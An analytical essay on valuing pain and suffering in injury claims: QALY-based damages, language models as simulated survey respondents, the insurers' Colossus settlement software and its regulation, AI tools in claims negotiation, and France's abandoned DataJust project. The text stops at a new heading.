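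### Adaptation and whose ratings count

Many people who become disabled are happier after a few years than healthy people expect, which psychologists call *hedonic adaptation*. In *Illusory Losses* (2008), Cass Sunstein argued that jurors underestimate this adaptation too, because they concentrate on the injury when they imagine living with it, while the victim eventually spends most of the day thinking about other things. Sunstein thought that people adapt much less well to chronic pain and mental illness, so juries may overpay for a lost finger and underpay for a permanent headache.

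If damages are for lost happiness, a court should prefer ratings by patients who have had time to adapt. In the worked example, using their ratings could reduce the quality-of-life loss from 0.20 to 0.10 and the award from €196,000 to €98,000. Patients with fractured vertebrae reported a loss of 0.26 after four months and 0.20 after two years. Visscher and Karapanou suggest that the drop may reflect adaptation, though it may also be partly due to the bone healing.

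There are two good arguments against cutting the award. Paul Menzel and colleagues observe that some victims cope by lowering their expectations or forgetting what full health was like. A careless driver has no obvious claim to pay less because the victim worked hard at coping. Sunstein himself accepted that someone can lose a capability, such as being able to walk, without becoming less happy, and that this loss deserves compensation.

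Visscher and Karapanou think a detailed questionnaire can capture both kinds of loss. A paralysed man might answer that he is happy and that he cannot walk, and both answers would affect his quality-of-life weight. This works only partly, because his answers would reflect his adaptation but the public's ratings would still decide how much being unable to walk lowers the weight. People with severe pain may also value pain differently from healthy people, either because they know more about it or because they want different things from life. A court can reasonably defer to them if they know more, but if they want different things, it has to decide whose preferences to follow.

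Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger oppose damages for lost enjoyment of life because people adapt so well to disability. They add that such awards reinforce the belief that a disabled life is a tragedy. This second argument is strongest when claimants, to be paid, must persuade a jury that their lives are no longer worth much. It is weaker against a modest fixed sum for losing the ability to walk, because claimants don't have to prove this to receive it.

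### Do QALYs undervalue disabled lives?

Disability groups have long objected to QALYs in health care. If a year with paralysis counts as 0.516 of a QALY, a treatment that gives a paralysed patient ten more years produces 5.16 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health. A health system that judged treatments only by cost per QALY would pay less to keep the paralysed patient alive.

American law restricts QALYs partly for this reason. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatments under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, over concerns that it would discriminate against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the scheme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. A 2024 federal rule prohibited health programmes that receive federal money from denying care using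 measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life. These rules apply to health care and do not stop courts from consulting health weights when setting damages.

In an injury claim, however, a low weight for paralysis increases the award, so a newly paralysed person benefits from the public's pessimism about disability. People who were already disabled or ill can receive less. Karapanou and Visscher assume that their 25-year-old had a weight of 0.9 before the accident. If a chronic illness had already lowered it to 0.7, paralysis would reduce it by only 0.184 instead of 0.384. The award would then fall from €439,000 to about €210,000, which would be hard to justify to him.

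Courts could avoid this by using the same starting weight for everyone, and could count any years of life lost at full value whatever the victim's health. Some health economists already count added years of life equally for all patients. A court that did this would put equal treatment ahead of measuring each person's loss, as Feinberg did for the September 11 families.

Ellen Smith Pryor raises a related doubt about the economists who say people would not insure against pain. Much of their evidence comes from people without disabilities, who may be unable to judge how useful money would be to them after an injury. The same doubt applies to a value set based on healthy people's guesses.

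### Humiliation, grief and scars

Suppose police officers strip-search a woman without a legal reason. She is humiliated, but a month later she can walk, wash, work and sleep as before and is not anxious or depressed. Her EQ-5D answers would then describe full health, so the formula would award her very little for the first month and nothing after that. Most people would say that she had suffered a serious wrong, but the questionnaire covers only her health, not how others treated her.

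Grief would reduce a person's quality-adjusted life years only to the extent that it made them anxious, depressed or unable to carry on with ordinary activities. Karapanou and Visscher limit their proposal to physical injuries that people survive, so they don't claim to price grief or humiliation. A court could add a separate sum for humiliation, but it would need another way to set the amount. Life-satisfaction surveys can detect the effects of grief, though estimates of its price in money have been unstable.

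Scars are a harder case because they are physical injuries. A facial scar may cause no pain or loss of movement, so it affects the weight mainly through anxiety or depression. If the claimant copes well, an EQ-5D score could miss most of what a court would want to compensate.

### Paying for a risk or for an injury

Visscher and Karapanou value an injury by what people would pay beforehand to avoid it. This approach gave $60,000 for the cyclist's leg. The law usually aims to restore victims to their earlier level of well-being, which can take more money because an extra euro is worth less to people the more they have.

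A person with €20,000 might consider an injury as bad as losing €5,000, a quarter of their money. If equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally to them, compensating them after the injury takes about €6,667, a third of their money. Visscher and Karapanou give a similar example, with €5,000 before the injury and about €7,000 after it. They prefer the lower figure because the higher one would lead drivers to spend more on avoiding accidents than potential victims think the protection is worth.

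This is a good reason if damages exist to make drivers careful. It is less persuasive to someone who has already lost a leg and wants the court to make up for it. For very severe injuries, there may be no sum that would restore the victim's well-being, so calculating beforehand at least produces a number. But most victims never made that calculation, and the number is an average of other people's willingness to pay.

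The surveys that put a monetary value on a QALY also mostly ask about gains from treatment, while courts deal with losses from accidents. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so Karapanou and Visscher acknowledge that their figures may be too low.

### Language models in place of survey respondents

Creating a value set takes a thousand or more interviews, while a language model can answer the same questions in minutes. No known study compares a model's ratings of EQ-5D states with a national value set, so what little evidence there is comes from similar tasks.

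The closest experiment, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), showed pairs of invented life stories to a sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in the person's income and age at death, and some included a sentence about hardship at work or good health. The main analysis covers 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. The researchers tested the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned them in training.

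Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about two-thirds of the time, so it predicted people's choices better than other people did. It was also more consistent than people were when given the same pair again. After allowing for noise, the researchers estimated that it identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned first.

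The model did less well at trading one thing against another, and jurors had a similar difficulty with dollar amounts. When the model answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 45 per cent more highly than people did relative to income, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the gap rose to about 127 per cent, too large to put down to chance. If a court's value per QALY were too high by the same proportion, the €196,000 award would become about €445,000.

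The result for good health would matter most for damages, but it is too uncertain to use. The good-health sentence affected the model's choices several times as strongly as people's, but the human estimate was too noisy to tell whether the two differ. The order of the stories also had too much influence, affecting GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's and in the opposite direction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in several models, whose economic choices were coherent but depended on irrelevant features of how researchers asked the question.

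Choices between treatments are closer to the questions in a health valuation survey. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested the older model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients created from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. The treatments differed in survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the next 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers consider this comparable to the accuracy of people who make medical decisions for someone else. With only five earlier choices, accuracy was 53 per cent, so the model needed a good deal of information about the patient to be useful.

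An average can hide large disagreements, and language models seem to reproduce them poorly. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* warns that models' simulated answers can vary less than real people's. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited models as survey respondents. A simple statistical method that had seen the real answers matched their spread and the links between them better than every language model did. When the method had to learn from different respondents, the best models roughly equalled it on the overall score, and they scored higher than it if differences between demographic groups were given more weight.

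Since a value set consists of averages, a model whose answers vary too little could still get the weights about right. But courts would need to know how much people disagreed about an injury to publish a range, and the model's answers would not reliably show this. The instructions to the model would also determine whose ratings count. A developer who told it to answer as a typical adult might get a loss of 0.20 for the broken vertebra, while one who told it to answer as a patient ten years after the accident might get 0.10. The second instruction would halve every award for the injury, and claimants might never see it.

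A model also has no years of life to give up. The British value set has some authority because 1,200 members of the public said what they would give up, and a simulation would lack that authority even if its weights were accurate. Simulating the interviews would also save little, since one round can serve a whole country for decades. Models would be more useful for finding confusing questions before the interviews start, or for suggesting which injuries existing questionnaires describe badly.

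## Settlement software, from Colossus to the AI tools of 2026

Insurers were scoring pain on a points scale years before Karapanou and Visscher proposed a health scale for courts. Most injury claims settle without a trial, so insurers' and lawyers' software has helped to price far more suffering than juries have. The best-known program is Colossus. An Australian government insurer that was losing money commissioned it in 1988, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) later sold it in the United States. By 2002, twelve of the twenty largest insurers in North America used it, according to Bonnett's *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages* (2005).

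Insurers had often valued difficult claims at a "round table", where their most experienced staff compared a case with earlier settlements and verdicts. Plitt (2013), in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*, describes Colossus as an attempt to recreate that meeting electronically at every employee's desk.

### From injury codes to dollars

The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) gives the most detailed official account of the program. It contains an agreement between state regulators and Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers. An adjuster, the employee who assesses a claim, entered details from the medical records under one or more of about 600 injury profiles and answered the program's questions about treatment, results and prognosis. About 10,000 rules converted the answers into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most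 serious injuries. A curve then converted the points into a dollar range for *general damages*, the insurers' term for pain, lost enjoyment of life and similar harms.

In an invented example, a driver's sore neck scores 400 points, which the local curve converts to $4,000 to $5,000. The adjuster enters $4,000 of medical bills and lost wages and decides that the driver was 10 per cent to blame. The program adds the $4,000, takes 10 per cent off the total and recommends a settlement of $7,200 to $8,100.

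The points correspond to jurors' sense of how serious an injury is, and the curve serves as the modulus that jurors lack. CSC supplied the points, and each insurer set its own dollar values. Representatives of CSC and the insurers met every year to agree on changes to the codes and severity values. The Milan tables also come from a private group, but that group includes victims' lawyers and publishes the results.

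According to Bonnett, the harms Colossus could not evaluate included deaths, scarring, post-traumatic stress and severe head injuries with cognitive damage, so it did not assign a value to grief.

Its figures also depended heavily on what the adjuster entered. In *Kosierowski v. Allstate*, a Pennsylvania case from 1999, the program first valued a claim at $11,624 to $13,824. The adjuster thought it was worth $50,000 to $60,000 and offered $50,000. Two days later, a second run with different entries gave $50,760 to $61,060, more than four times as much for the same injury. As with Italy's disability percentages, a fixed conversion into money does not remove differences in how people describe the injury.

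### Tuning the program to past settlements

Insurers called setting the curve *tuning*. Experienced adjusters first agreed on values for hypothetical claims, and the insurer compared the program's figures with claims it had already settled. Allstate retuned the program every 12 to 18 months. It divided the country into 119 regions and generally created a new one within a state when similar claims there settled for amounts more than 10 per cent apart.

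The main measure was the *payment rate*:

payment rate = total paid on a group of claims / total the program recommended for them

Allstate aimed for a rate of 1.00. If it had paid $9 million on claims for which the program recommended $10 million, the rate would be 0.90, and Allstate would normally lower the curve. Romano and Hunter (2012) explain in *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, that the recommended amount was the top of the range. Mark Romano had been in charge of tuning at Allstate but was by then campaigning against the process. If adjusters treat the top of the range as a ceiling, payments will average less than the top, and each retuning will lower the next range.

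An insurer could also deliberately cut the figures. If it tuned the program to a payment rate of 1.25, a claim that used to settle for $10,000 would get a top recommendation of $8,000. Every claimant would lose the same 20 per cent, so the awards would be as consistent as before.

Insurers could also influence the result in a less obvious way, by choosing which past claims to include. Romano and Hunter say that insurers "scrubbed" the data and that some left out jury verdicts to lower the figures. They argue that a verdict is the best evidence of what a claim is worth. Allstate said it had considered verdicts when it set its base values. There is a case for caution with verdicts, since they vary so much and come from an unusual group of claims. But a claimant who rejects an offer can go to a jury, and a program that ignores verdicts leaves out this source of the claimant's bargaining power.

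The 2010 agreement set out which claims Allstate would exclude in future, though this does not prove what it had excluded before. They included claims where the insurer paid nothing or no more than the bills and lost wages, claims where the victim was partly to blame, and claims where the payment reached the policy limit. Not all of these exclusions favour the insurer, since leaving out payments of zero raises the average. If a policy pays at most $50,000 for an injury that would otherwise have brought $150,000, excluding the claim keeps a figure that is too low out of the program's data, but it also leaves fewer serious injuries in the data.

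A more suspect rule required staff to review any claim that settled for at least 50 per cent more or less than the program's top figure. They could remove the claim if factors the program ignored had strongly influenced the payment. The rule was not symmetrical, because a payment can easily be 300 per cent above a figure but never more than 100 per cent below it. It also made the claims whose settlements differed most from the program's figure the most likely to be removed from the data.

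The list did not exclude claims from people without a lawyer, who may have accepted a low offer because they needed the money. The curve therefore reflected what people would settle for, which can be well below what a court would have awarded. This made it a sensible way to predict settlements, but the insurer used it to decide what to offer.

### "Savings" and "consistency" in court

In 2005, Georgia Hensley brought a class action in Miller County, Arkansas, against CSC and many insurers. The plaintiffs alleged that the insurers had used Colossus and similar programs to underpay customers who had claimed on their own policies after uninsured or underinsured drivers injured them. The case produced millions of pages of documents, and Romano and Hunter published extracts from those the court had made public.

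CSC's director of Colossus services testified that savings for a number of customers had at one point averaged about 19 or 19.8 per cent. A vice president agreed that an insurer could turn the figures up and down like a water spigot. An internal Allstate document described a program tuned to about 20 per cent below what the company's offices had been paying on average. CSC advised its consultants to replace the word "savings" with a vaguer one, such as "consistency" or "benefit". In 2005 one employee complained in an email that clients had not spent millions on Colossus "just to get consistent".

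A consumer group chose these extracts, but they are the companies' own words and leave little doubt that CSC sold the program as a way to pay less. They are weaker evidence that claimants received too little, because salespeople have reasons to exaggerate savings and some of the savings may have come from claims that insurers used to overpay. ISO, which was selling a competing program, told potential customers that the savings from Colossus shrank over time to between 1 and 7 per cent because adjusters learned which answers produced the figure they wanted. ISO said its own program would catch adjusters doing this.

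No court decided whether the allegations were true. Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million* reports that the insurers who settled denied wrongdoing and said they wanted to avoid the rising cost of litigation. Romano and Hunter put the payments to class members at over $400 million. That sum is weak evidence that the allegations were true because, according to Arkansas Business, the local law firm behind the case had a wider strategy of forcing large settlements in Miller County without any ruling on the merits. The US Supreme Court ended a key part of that strategy in 2013.

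Elsewhere, judges mostly asked whether the adjuster had exercised independent judgment. The court in *Kosierowski* noted that the adjuster's first offer of $50,000 was well above the program's first range. It held that the use of Colossus was irrelevant to the bad-faith claim because the adjuster had not relied on the program alone. In *Milhone v. Allstate* (2003), the final offer was also above the program's range, and the claimant lost for similar reasons.

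A California appeal court refused in 2006 to let more than a million policyholders sue together over Colossus. Troutman's *California Court of Appeal Refuses To Permit Bad Faith Class Action* explains that each of them would have had to prove bad faith individually. That requirement makes bias in the software hard to challenge. If a million people each had a $5,000 payment cut by 20 per cent, they would lose $1 billion in total, but few of them could afford to sue over their own $1,000. Anyone who did sue would have trouble showing from a single file that the software undervalued claims in general.

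### What the regulators found

State regulators were better placed to study claims in aggregate. In March 2009, Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining how Allstate had handled injury claims since the mid-1990s. The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the work, reviewed over a million pages and analysed data on nearly two million claims.

The examiners found that Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims. Over 90 per cent of these claims settled within an "evaluation range", which a senior employee and the adjuster set together after considering the program's figure and other evidence. They found no rule requiring staff to follow the program.

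The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims" and found no evidence that Allstate had acted improperly in tuning the program or choosing claims, but they concluded that managers needed to supervise both more closely. The New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement* (2010) was more critical, saying that the company had failed to tune the program consistently across regions. A New York official told Hemenway (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators" and did not always reflect recent settlements.

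The examination was meant to include a third phase, a review of individual claim files, but the lead regulators decided they did not need it. The agreement therefore contains no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular person fairly. Without the files, the examiners could not check whether adjusters had recorded lasting pain as resolved, which Romano and Hunter say is one way insurers could lower a figure without changing the curve. The examiners also never interviewed Romano.

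Allstate had redesigned its claims process because its payments were rising faster than inflation and other insurers' payments. If the earlier payments had been too generous, a 20 per cent cut would have corrected a bias rather than created one. Data on two million settlements can show that payments fell, but not whether the earlier payments were fair.

Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it agreed to:

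- tell claimants that it might use Colossus to assess their injuries;
- follow a written procedure for tuning and audit its own compliance;
- impose no rule that adjusters settle solely on the program's figure;
- give adjusters no incentive to settle above or below that figure;
- pay $10 million into a fund for regulators, mainly to train them to examine claims software.

None of the $10 million went to claimants. Romano and Hunter welcomed the notice but wanted people to receive the program's full report on their injury so they could correct mistakes. They also pointed out that the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. The agreement expired at the end of 2015.

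### The insurers' defence

Bonnett makes the best case for the software. She imagines a driver with a broken thigh bone, $35,000 of medical bills and $15,000 of lost wages. Lawyers and adjusters traditionally valued such a claim by rules of thumb. Multiplying the $50,000 of financial losses by three gives $150,000, and by ten gives $500,000. Allowing $100 for each of 365 days of treatment and adding the financial losses gives $86,500, while $500 a day gives $232,500. Two Ohio juries had awarded $128,800 and $250,000 for this kind of injury.

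A program that gives two people with the same fracture the same settlement range is therefore an improvement. Bonnett argues that using it is evidence of good faith, because it makes an adjuster consider the details of the injury instead of picking a multiplier. She relied mainly on insurance industry sources for how the program worked, but the regulators also accepted that such software could make claims handling more objective and efficient. "As a concept, there is nothing wrong with using this software," the New York official told Hemenway.

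The defence applies to the complaint about noise but not to the one about bias. Neither side published a test in which several adjusters entered the same medical file, so it is unclear how much of the promised consistency insurers achieved.

### Insurers' tools in 2026

Insurers now use AI far more widely, though mostly for parts of a claim other than valuing pain. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), by two lawyers, lists State Farm, Allstate, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA among the companies that use it in claims or underwriting. Surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, show that insurers widely use AI to estimate claims and decide which need attention first. These findings do not show how many insurers use a model to generate a suggested sum for pain.

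Newer systems can also use evidence that Colossus did not request from adjusters. Green (2026), in *A $1,200 claim took eight months*, reports that claims software can use photographs of a damaged car to estimate the force of the impact and the likelihood of injury. This could help an insurer pay an obvious claim quickly or spot a false one, but it could also count against someone with a fragile spine who was badly hurt in a minor collision. The law generally makes a careless driver pay for the injury the victim suffered, even if most people would have been unharmed, so the photograph should not outweigh good medical evidence.

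### Demands written by AI, and what they have changed

Lawyers for injured people now also have generative AI tools, which can turn medical records, bills, police reports and the client's account into an organised demand letter. An analyst at CCC, which sells data and software for car insurance claims, says this reduces days of work to hours. Mingopoulos (2026), in *The AI Arms Race in Claims*, writes that law firms are producing demands in volumes unthinkable two years earlier. That article is sponsored content for Wisedocs, which sells insurers a way to respond, so it is best read as advertising.

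The most cited evidence of an effect on payments comes from CCC. Jergler (2026) reports in *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* that injuries accounted for 52.3 per cent of the total paid for car injuries and vehicle damage, up from 44.4 per cent in 2022. The average injury payment rose 21 per cent in two years. CCC calls AI a "force multiplier", partly because the increase began around the time generative AI became popular, and cites a survey in which 41 per cent of law firms said they used it.

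But rising medical expenses may be a simpler explanation for much of the increase. In CCC's own figures, the average medical expenses that claimants submitted rose from $24,300 in early 2023 to $32,300 in early 2026, or about 10 per cent a year, and the average payment rose at about the same rate. Payments could have grown this fast even if insurers had valued pain as before relative to medical costs. AI may have helped lawyers find and document more bills, but the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

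Some firms use data to estimate what a jury would award. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) describes *JuryBall*, a book and app by three trial lawyers who recommend testing a case on hundreds of online mock jurors, each costing less than $60. In the lawyers' showcase example, the defence offered $15 million to a victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico. The mock juries indicated that even a poor result at trial would bring at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million.

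The method gave the client a good reason to reject the offer, but the mock juries' minimum was less than a sixth of the verdict, so the example is little evidence of how precisely mock juries can forecast. The authors also chose the example for a book that they sell for $200. A fair test would count the cases in which clients turned down an offer because of such research and then lost. The insurers and defence lawyers who told Rabb that these methods drive up awards also have an interest in the answer, and they offered anecdotes rather than measurements.

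*AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who says that plaintiffs' firms use AI to find the cases most likely to produce an enormous verdict. The article also argues that AI makes it worthwhile to pursue claims that once cost too much to prepare. Insurers see this as a new expense, but someone with a genuine injury worth $8,000 may now find a lawyer to take the case. Higher total payments would therefore not by themselves show that anything had gone wrong.

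Clients consult chatbots as well. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that this gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to settle. They may be right, although lawyers also have reason to dislike clients who question their advice.

Whoever writes the prompt can strongly influence an AI estimate. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*, Jergler (2026) reports that Timothy Wieneke, who runs a company that handles property claims, says he can halve or triple an estimate for the same repairs by changing the instructions. People can check a repair estimate against a roofer's invoice, but no comparable check exists for pain, so a figure that a lawyer or insurer has steered in this way would be much harder to challenge.

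### When each side's tool learns from the other's

Past settlements are the natural training data for both sides' tools, and those tools partly shape each new settlement. Suppose similar neck injuries have been settling for $20,000. The insurer's tool recommends an opening offer below the latest typical settlement, the claimant's tool recommends an opening demand above it, and the parties settle halfway between the two. Both tools then update on the new settlement, and the process repeats.

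| Insurer's opening offer | Claimant's opening demand | Settlement after one round | Settlement after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below | 20% above | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% below | 40% above | $22,000 | $32,210 |
| 40% below | 20% above | $18,000 | $11,810 |

The injury is the same in every row. In the second and third rows, the value changes only because one side opens more aggressively, and the tools then use the result as evidence of what the injury is worth. In the first row, the figure stays at $20,000 indefinitely, even if it was wrong to begin with.

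Real settlements would not drift without limit, because a claimant who receives a very low offer can go to trial, and so can an insurer that faces an absurd demand. But if a claimant would have to spend $15,000 to win $25,000 at trial, an offer of $11,000 is better. Verdicts therefore only loosely limit settlements for small injuries, which make up most claims. Jurors may also have heard a demand from one of the tools, and such anchors move awards.

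The two tools' valuations might come to match closely, which would make negotiations quick and cheap. But the match would not be good evidence of accuracy, because the valuations would not be independent. Each tool would have learned from settlements that the other helped to produce.

The effect would also be uneven. A large insurer can learn from all the claims it settles, while a law firm sees mainly the cases it handles. Someone with no lawyer may have no tool at all, and if they accept a low offer, it becomes part of the data used to value the next person's claim.

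### Rules on AI in claims

American insurance law already applies to claim decisions, whether or not software helped make them. Most states have rules modelled on the NAIC's claims standards, which require insurers to try to settle claims fairly when liability is reasonably clear. But in most states only policyholders can sue an insurer for bad faith. A cyclist injured by a driver usually has to sue the driver, and can only complain to a regulator about how the driver's insurer valued her pain.

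In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. It calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, covering testing, internal audit and software from vendors. Decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, and regulators can ask for the records. Many of these requirements resemble those Allstate agreed to in 2010, but they apply to the whole industry.

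Colorado went further in one respect with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The law covers claims management as well as pricing. It could matter if a model made lower offers to some groups because they had accepted less in the past, but it would not help if the model undervalued everyone's pain equally. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but its list does not mention valuing motor injury claims.

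Under the NAIC bulletin, insurers should also have procedures for telling consumers that they use AI, but the bulletin does not require them to disclose the figure a model produced or the facts behind it. If an adjuster wrongly records a claimant's neck injury as healed, she cannot discover the error from the notice alone, even though correcting it might raise her offer more than any argument about what pain is worth.

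## DataJust: the French state's attempt to learn a schedule from judgments

The French justice ministry tried to build a free public reference for injury awards that claimants, insurers and judges could all consult. Software would calculate the amounts from thousands of judgments. The ministry proposed the reference in a draft reform of civil liability in March 2017, obtained a decree for the project, called DataJust, on 27 March 2020, and abandoned it in January 2022 before the public could use it.

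Deleris (2020), one of the ministry officials involved, explained in the talk *Datajust* why the ministry wanted DataJust. Compensation in France varied a good deal with the cause of the injury, whether the claim settled or went to court, and which of the country's two court systems heard it. (Administrative courts hear claims against public bodies, such as public hospitals, and civil courts hear most others.) The draft reform therefore proposed a single list of types of loss, a single medical scale for lasting disability and indicative reference amounts for nonpecuniary losses. As drafted, this was more complete than Italy's national table, which was issued without an official medical scale for serious injuries.

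### Four purposes for one algorithm

*Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (JORF 2020) gave the ministry two years to develop an algorithm that would serve to:

- evaluate past and future public policy on civil and administrative liability;
- draw up an indicative reference for compensating bodily injury;
- inform the parties and help them estimate what victims could claim, so that more cases settle;
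- inform the judges who decide such claims.

The decree did not separate these purposes, though they call for different figures. Officials evaluating a policy need an accurate record of what courts awarded, including the odd results. A victim considering an insurer's offer needs to know what the court that would hear her case is likely to award. A judge who looks up an official range may well treat it as a recommendation, whatever its label.

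### The Dintilhac heads

French lawyers sort the losses from an injury using the *Dintilhac classification*, named after the judge who chaired the group that wrote it in 2005. It separates financial from nonpecuniary losses, the victim's losses from those of relatives, and losses before and after *consolidation*, the date when the injury stabilises. It does not set amounts of compensation. Some of its categories of nonpecuniary loss would apply to the cyclist with the broken leg as follows.

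| Head of loss | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Suffering endured | Pain and distress until the leg stabilises |
| Permanent functional deficit | Lasting loss of movement, and the pain on stairs for the rest of her life |
| Loss of amenity | No more hill walking |
| Aesthetic harm | A scar or a limp |
| Harm to affection | Her family's grief, if the driver had killed her |

A program that learns from judgments has to keep the first two heads apart, although a judge may describe both simply as pain.

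Deleris expected the reference to show an indicative range of court awards for each head. Adding these ranges together can be misleading. If each range left out the lowest tenth of awards, and awards for the cyclist's four heads varied independently along bell curves of similar width, only about one total in 200 would be as low as the sum of the four lower ends. Real awards to the same person probably tend to rise and fall together, which makes such low totals more common, but an insurer who offered the bottom of every official range would still be offering unusually little.

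### From judgments to data

The ministry used appeal decisions from 2017 to 2019 in both court systems. The most detailed account of what it did with them is *DataJust*, a set of slides that its civil law department, the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, presented in June 2022.

The team, which had one data scientist, first selected the decisions about bodily injury and excluded those under separate compensation schemes, such as the one for asbestos. Scripts cleaned the text and tried to find the relevant passages. Six annotators with legal training corrected the results by hand, and the team used the corrected judgments to train a machine-learning model that would extract the same information from other decisions.

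For each Dintilhac head, the system looked for the sums the victim claimed, the other side offered and the judge awarded, along with the judge's reasons. It also looked for facts about the victim, the cause of the injury and its after-effects. The ministry meant to turn this into a search engine, descriptive statistics and the reference itself.

Having all three sums would have been valuable in itself. A victim might, for example, have claimed €15,000 for suffering, the insurer offered €6,000 and the court awarded €9,000. With records like this from thousands of real French cases, and good data on severity, researchers could have looked for signs of anchoring.

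### "Purely indicative"

The decree appeared during France's first Covid lockdown, which angered many lawyers. The senator Jean-Marie Mizzon reported their anger in *Algorithmes et justice prédictive* (2020), and the deputy Josiane Corneloup passed on similar worries in *Mise en œuvre DataJust*. According to a question in the Sénat's *Publication du décret n° 2020-356 portant création du traitement DataJust* (2022), associations for people harmed by medicines also regretted that nobody had consulted them. The national bar council took a milder position. Sophie Ferry, who chaired its innovation commission, said that the bar did not oppose the project in principle but could not support it without guarantees for people's rights or a part in the work.

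The most serious objection was about the method. French law requires *full compensation*, meaning the person responsible must restore the victim, as exactly as possible, to the position they would have been in without the injury. The deputy Claire O'Petit, in *Décret « DataJust » du 27 mars 2020*, asked whether a reference built from past awards could respect that principle.

The ministry answered in May 2020 that the reference would be purely indicative, that it would revise the figures regularly and that victims would still be compensated in full. It attributed the timing of the decree to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also reviews draft decrees for the government. It added that practitioners already relied on unofficial references, while victims and insurers had no official, free and reliable tool.

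That last point is strong, because insurers know much more about awards than injured people without lawyers do. But "indicative" means only that a judge is legally free to depart from the number, and judges may still follow it in practice.

Petitprez and Bigot (2020), in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l'évaluation du dommage corporel ?*, describe how a non-binding figure could become binding in practice. A judge sees that most colleagues awarded a certain amount and finds it reassuring to do the same. The new judgment is added to the database and enlarges the majority, which puts more pressure on the next judge. Eventually, judges might find that all their predecessors had awarded the same amount. The draft reform would have encouraged this, since it called for revising the reference every three years based on the average of court awards. If every judge awarded the average,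 it would never change, even if prices rose.

The two legal scholars suggest, as an example, that such a system could have prevented French courts from recognising *préjudice d'établissement*, the lost chance of founding a family, as a separate loss. Courts once treated it as part of lost amenity or sexual harm, and separated it as judges' ideas changed about what a severely disabled person should have to give up. Software trained on the earlier awards would have had no category for it. The example shows that valuations need room to change, but not that DataJust would have removed that room. Lawyers could still have argued for a new head of loss, and a search engine might have helped them find the first judgments that recognised one.

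### The privacy case

The ministry's software also needed a lot of personal information. The decree covered victims' dates of birth, sex, place of residence, injuries, earlier medical history, work and finances, as well as criminal offences and civil faults. Before sending the judgments, court staff had to remove the parties' names but not other people's. The ministry did not have to tell people individually that it was using their data, and nobody could object. Only named groups of ministry staff could see the data, and the ministry had to erase all of it within two years.

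La Quadrature du Net, an online civil liberties association, asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree. In *Mémoire complémentaire*, the association's lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, argued that the four purposes were too vague for data protection law, that the ministry was collecting more data than it needed and that it should have asked for consent. He called the fees of medical experts irrelevant, and noted that anyone with access to the original judgments could use the case numbers to find the parties' names.

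Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh was right that the decree was vague, since it came with no specification of what the algorithm should produce. The claim that the Dintilhac classification could already achieve the same result without personal data is weaker, because the classification lists heads of damage without sums, so a victim cannot use it to judge whether an offer is low. Requiring consent would probably also have left gaps in the data, because people who agree to share a judgment about their injuries may differ from those who refuse.

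The data protection authority, the CNIL, gave two opinions on the project, in June 2019 and January 2020. According to Le Monde du Droit's *Datajust ou la loi de l'algorithme* (2022), the CNIL warned that discriminatory practices could bias the algorithm. It wanted an assessment of the development phase and a detailed description of the algorithms if the ministry went on to offer the tool to the public. It also questioned the need for data on civil faults. The ministry's later difficulties suggest that this data was needed, because a victim who was partly to blame receives less, and a program without data on fault would treat the reduced award as full compensation.

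Shortly before the hearing, the ministry defended the breadth of the data by saying that development would show which items were useful. In the association's final submission, *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021) called this an admission that nobody yet knew whether the data were necessary. This is a dilemma for such projects, because the law requires them to justify using a detail such as a victim's earlier illness before they can find out whether it affects awards.

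The Conseil d'État rejected the challenge on 30 December 2021, as the AI trade magazine ActuIA reported. The ministry dropped the project anyway on 13 January 2022.

### Why the ministry gave up

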